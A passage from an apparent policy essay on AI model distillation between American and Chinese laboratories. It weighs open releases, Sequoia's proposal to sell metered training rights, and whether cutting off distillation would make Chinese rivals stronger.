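C's developer may also have alternatives to B. If another open model trails A by seven months and the defences don't affect it, C's developer can learn from that model and finish after ten months. The three-month delay to B would then delay C by only one month. Several Chinese laboratories publish strong models, so slowing one laboratory may barely affect people further down the chain.

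### A lawful direct route

Another approach is to let developers learn from A legally, so that they don't need B. The simplest way is for A's owner to publish an open model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, whose licence allows developers to learn from it in this way. The owner can also decide before release which abilities to include.

But gpt-oss was released in August 2025, and Chinese laboratories have since published stronger models. An open release from a closed-model company can replace Kimi or GLM as a teacher only if it is about as good, and the company has commercial reasons to reserve such a model for paying customers. The company also can't stop Chinese laboratories from learning from a model it has published.

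Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google Cloud offer their customers official ways to distil models. These are useful to a company that wants a small model for a particular task, but not to one that wants to build a rival to GPT, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* proposes a paid option for those companies. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, has a financial interest in start-ups getting cheaper access to strong models. Sequoia's example is Inkling, because any American capability that reached Inkling through Kimi K2.5 came by way of China.

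Under the proposal, frontier laboratories would sell training rights to verified companies in Western and allied countries. Each laboratory would meter and audit the use. It could limit the rights to particular capabilities or to models somewhat behind its best, and could withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. If no voluntary market developed, the US government could eventually make such access a condition of major AI contracts.

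Sequoia's evidence of dependence is that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That shows which models developers prefer to modify, but not how much they use the results or whether they would pay for an American teacher model.

The price of a licence would have to compete with free downloads. If B trails A by six months, a licence to learn from versions of A that are eight months old is worth little. If better defences increase the lag to nine months, the same licence offers a one-month advantage. Defences and licences could therefore support each other, but an owner would have to sell access to fairly recent models. Even then, the newer model might not be the better teacher. In the s1 experiment, the open R1 produced a better student than Google's closed model did.

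The owner could audit a buyer more easily than it could investigate a stranger, because the contract could require the buyer to hand over training records. The owner would need those records because attribution tests can't reliably distinguish A's students from B's. The records would also show whether the buyer had used A's answers for subjects outside the licence. However, a coding licence that excludes hacking may be hard to write, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

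A more basic problem is that Sequoia's proposal would let buyers publish their models. Each published model would become a new B that anyone could train on, including the laboratories that the proposal excludes. The first step in the chain would be lawful and paid for, but A's owner would have no more control over later steps than it has now. A licence that required buyers to keep their weights private would avoid this, but it would not produce the American open models that Sequoia wants.

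### Whether dependence keeps rivals behind

Kevin Xu argues that cutting Chinese laboratories off from distillation could make them stronger rivals later, which would give American laboratories a reason not to stop it completely. Lambert relays this argument in Interconnects and compares the trade-off to the dispute over restricting chip exports.

Zhipu's GLM-5.4 partly fits the argument. Zhipu released this 750-billion-parameter model, which has a new design, while GLM-5.5 was late, and says it matches models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Xu would expect this sort of innovation from a laboratory under pressure. But Zhipu may have begun the design long before the safeguards improved, and Moonshot reportedly responded to them by finding other models to distil.

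The argument also assumes that a laboratory mostly chooses between copying and learning to innovate. Many do both, and they can spend the time that distillation saves on original research, so depending on distillation may not hold them back for long.

CNAS sees more danger in the short term because AI is starting to speed up AI research. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If better models speed up development of the next ones, a laboratory that catches up now could keep benefiting, and an American lead of a few months could matter more than it used to. Xu's argument is stronger if progress depends mainly on researchers' skills, which take years to build.

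Neither view settles what to do about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If a downloadable model can help criminals attack hospitals, delaying it by three months gives hospitals more time to fix their software, whether or not Zhipu becomes a stronger competitor later.
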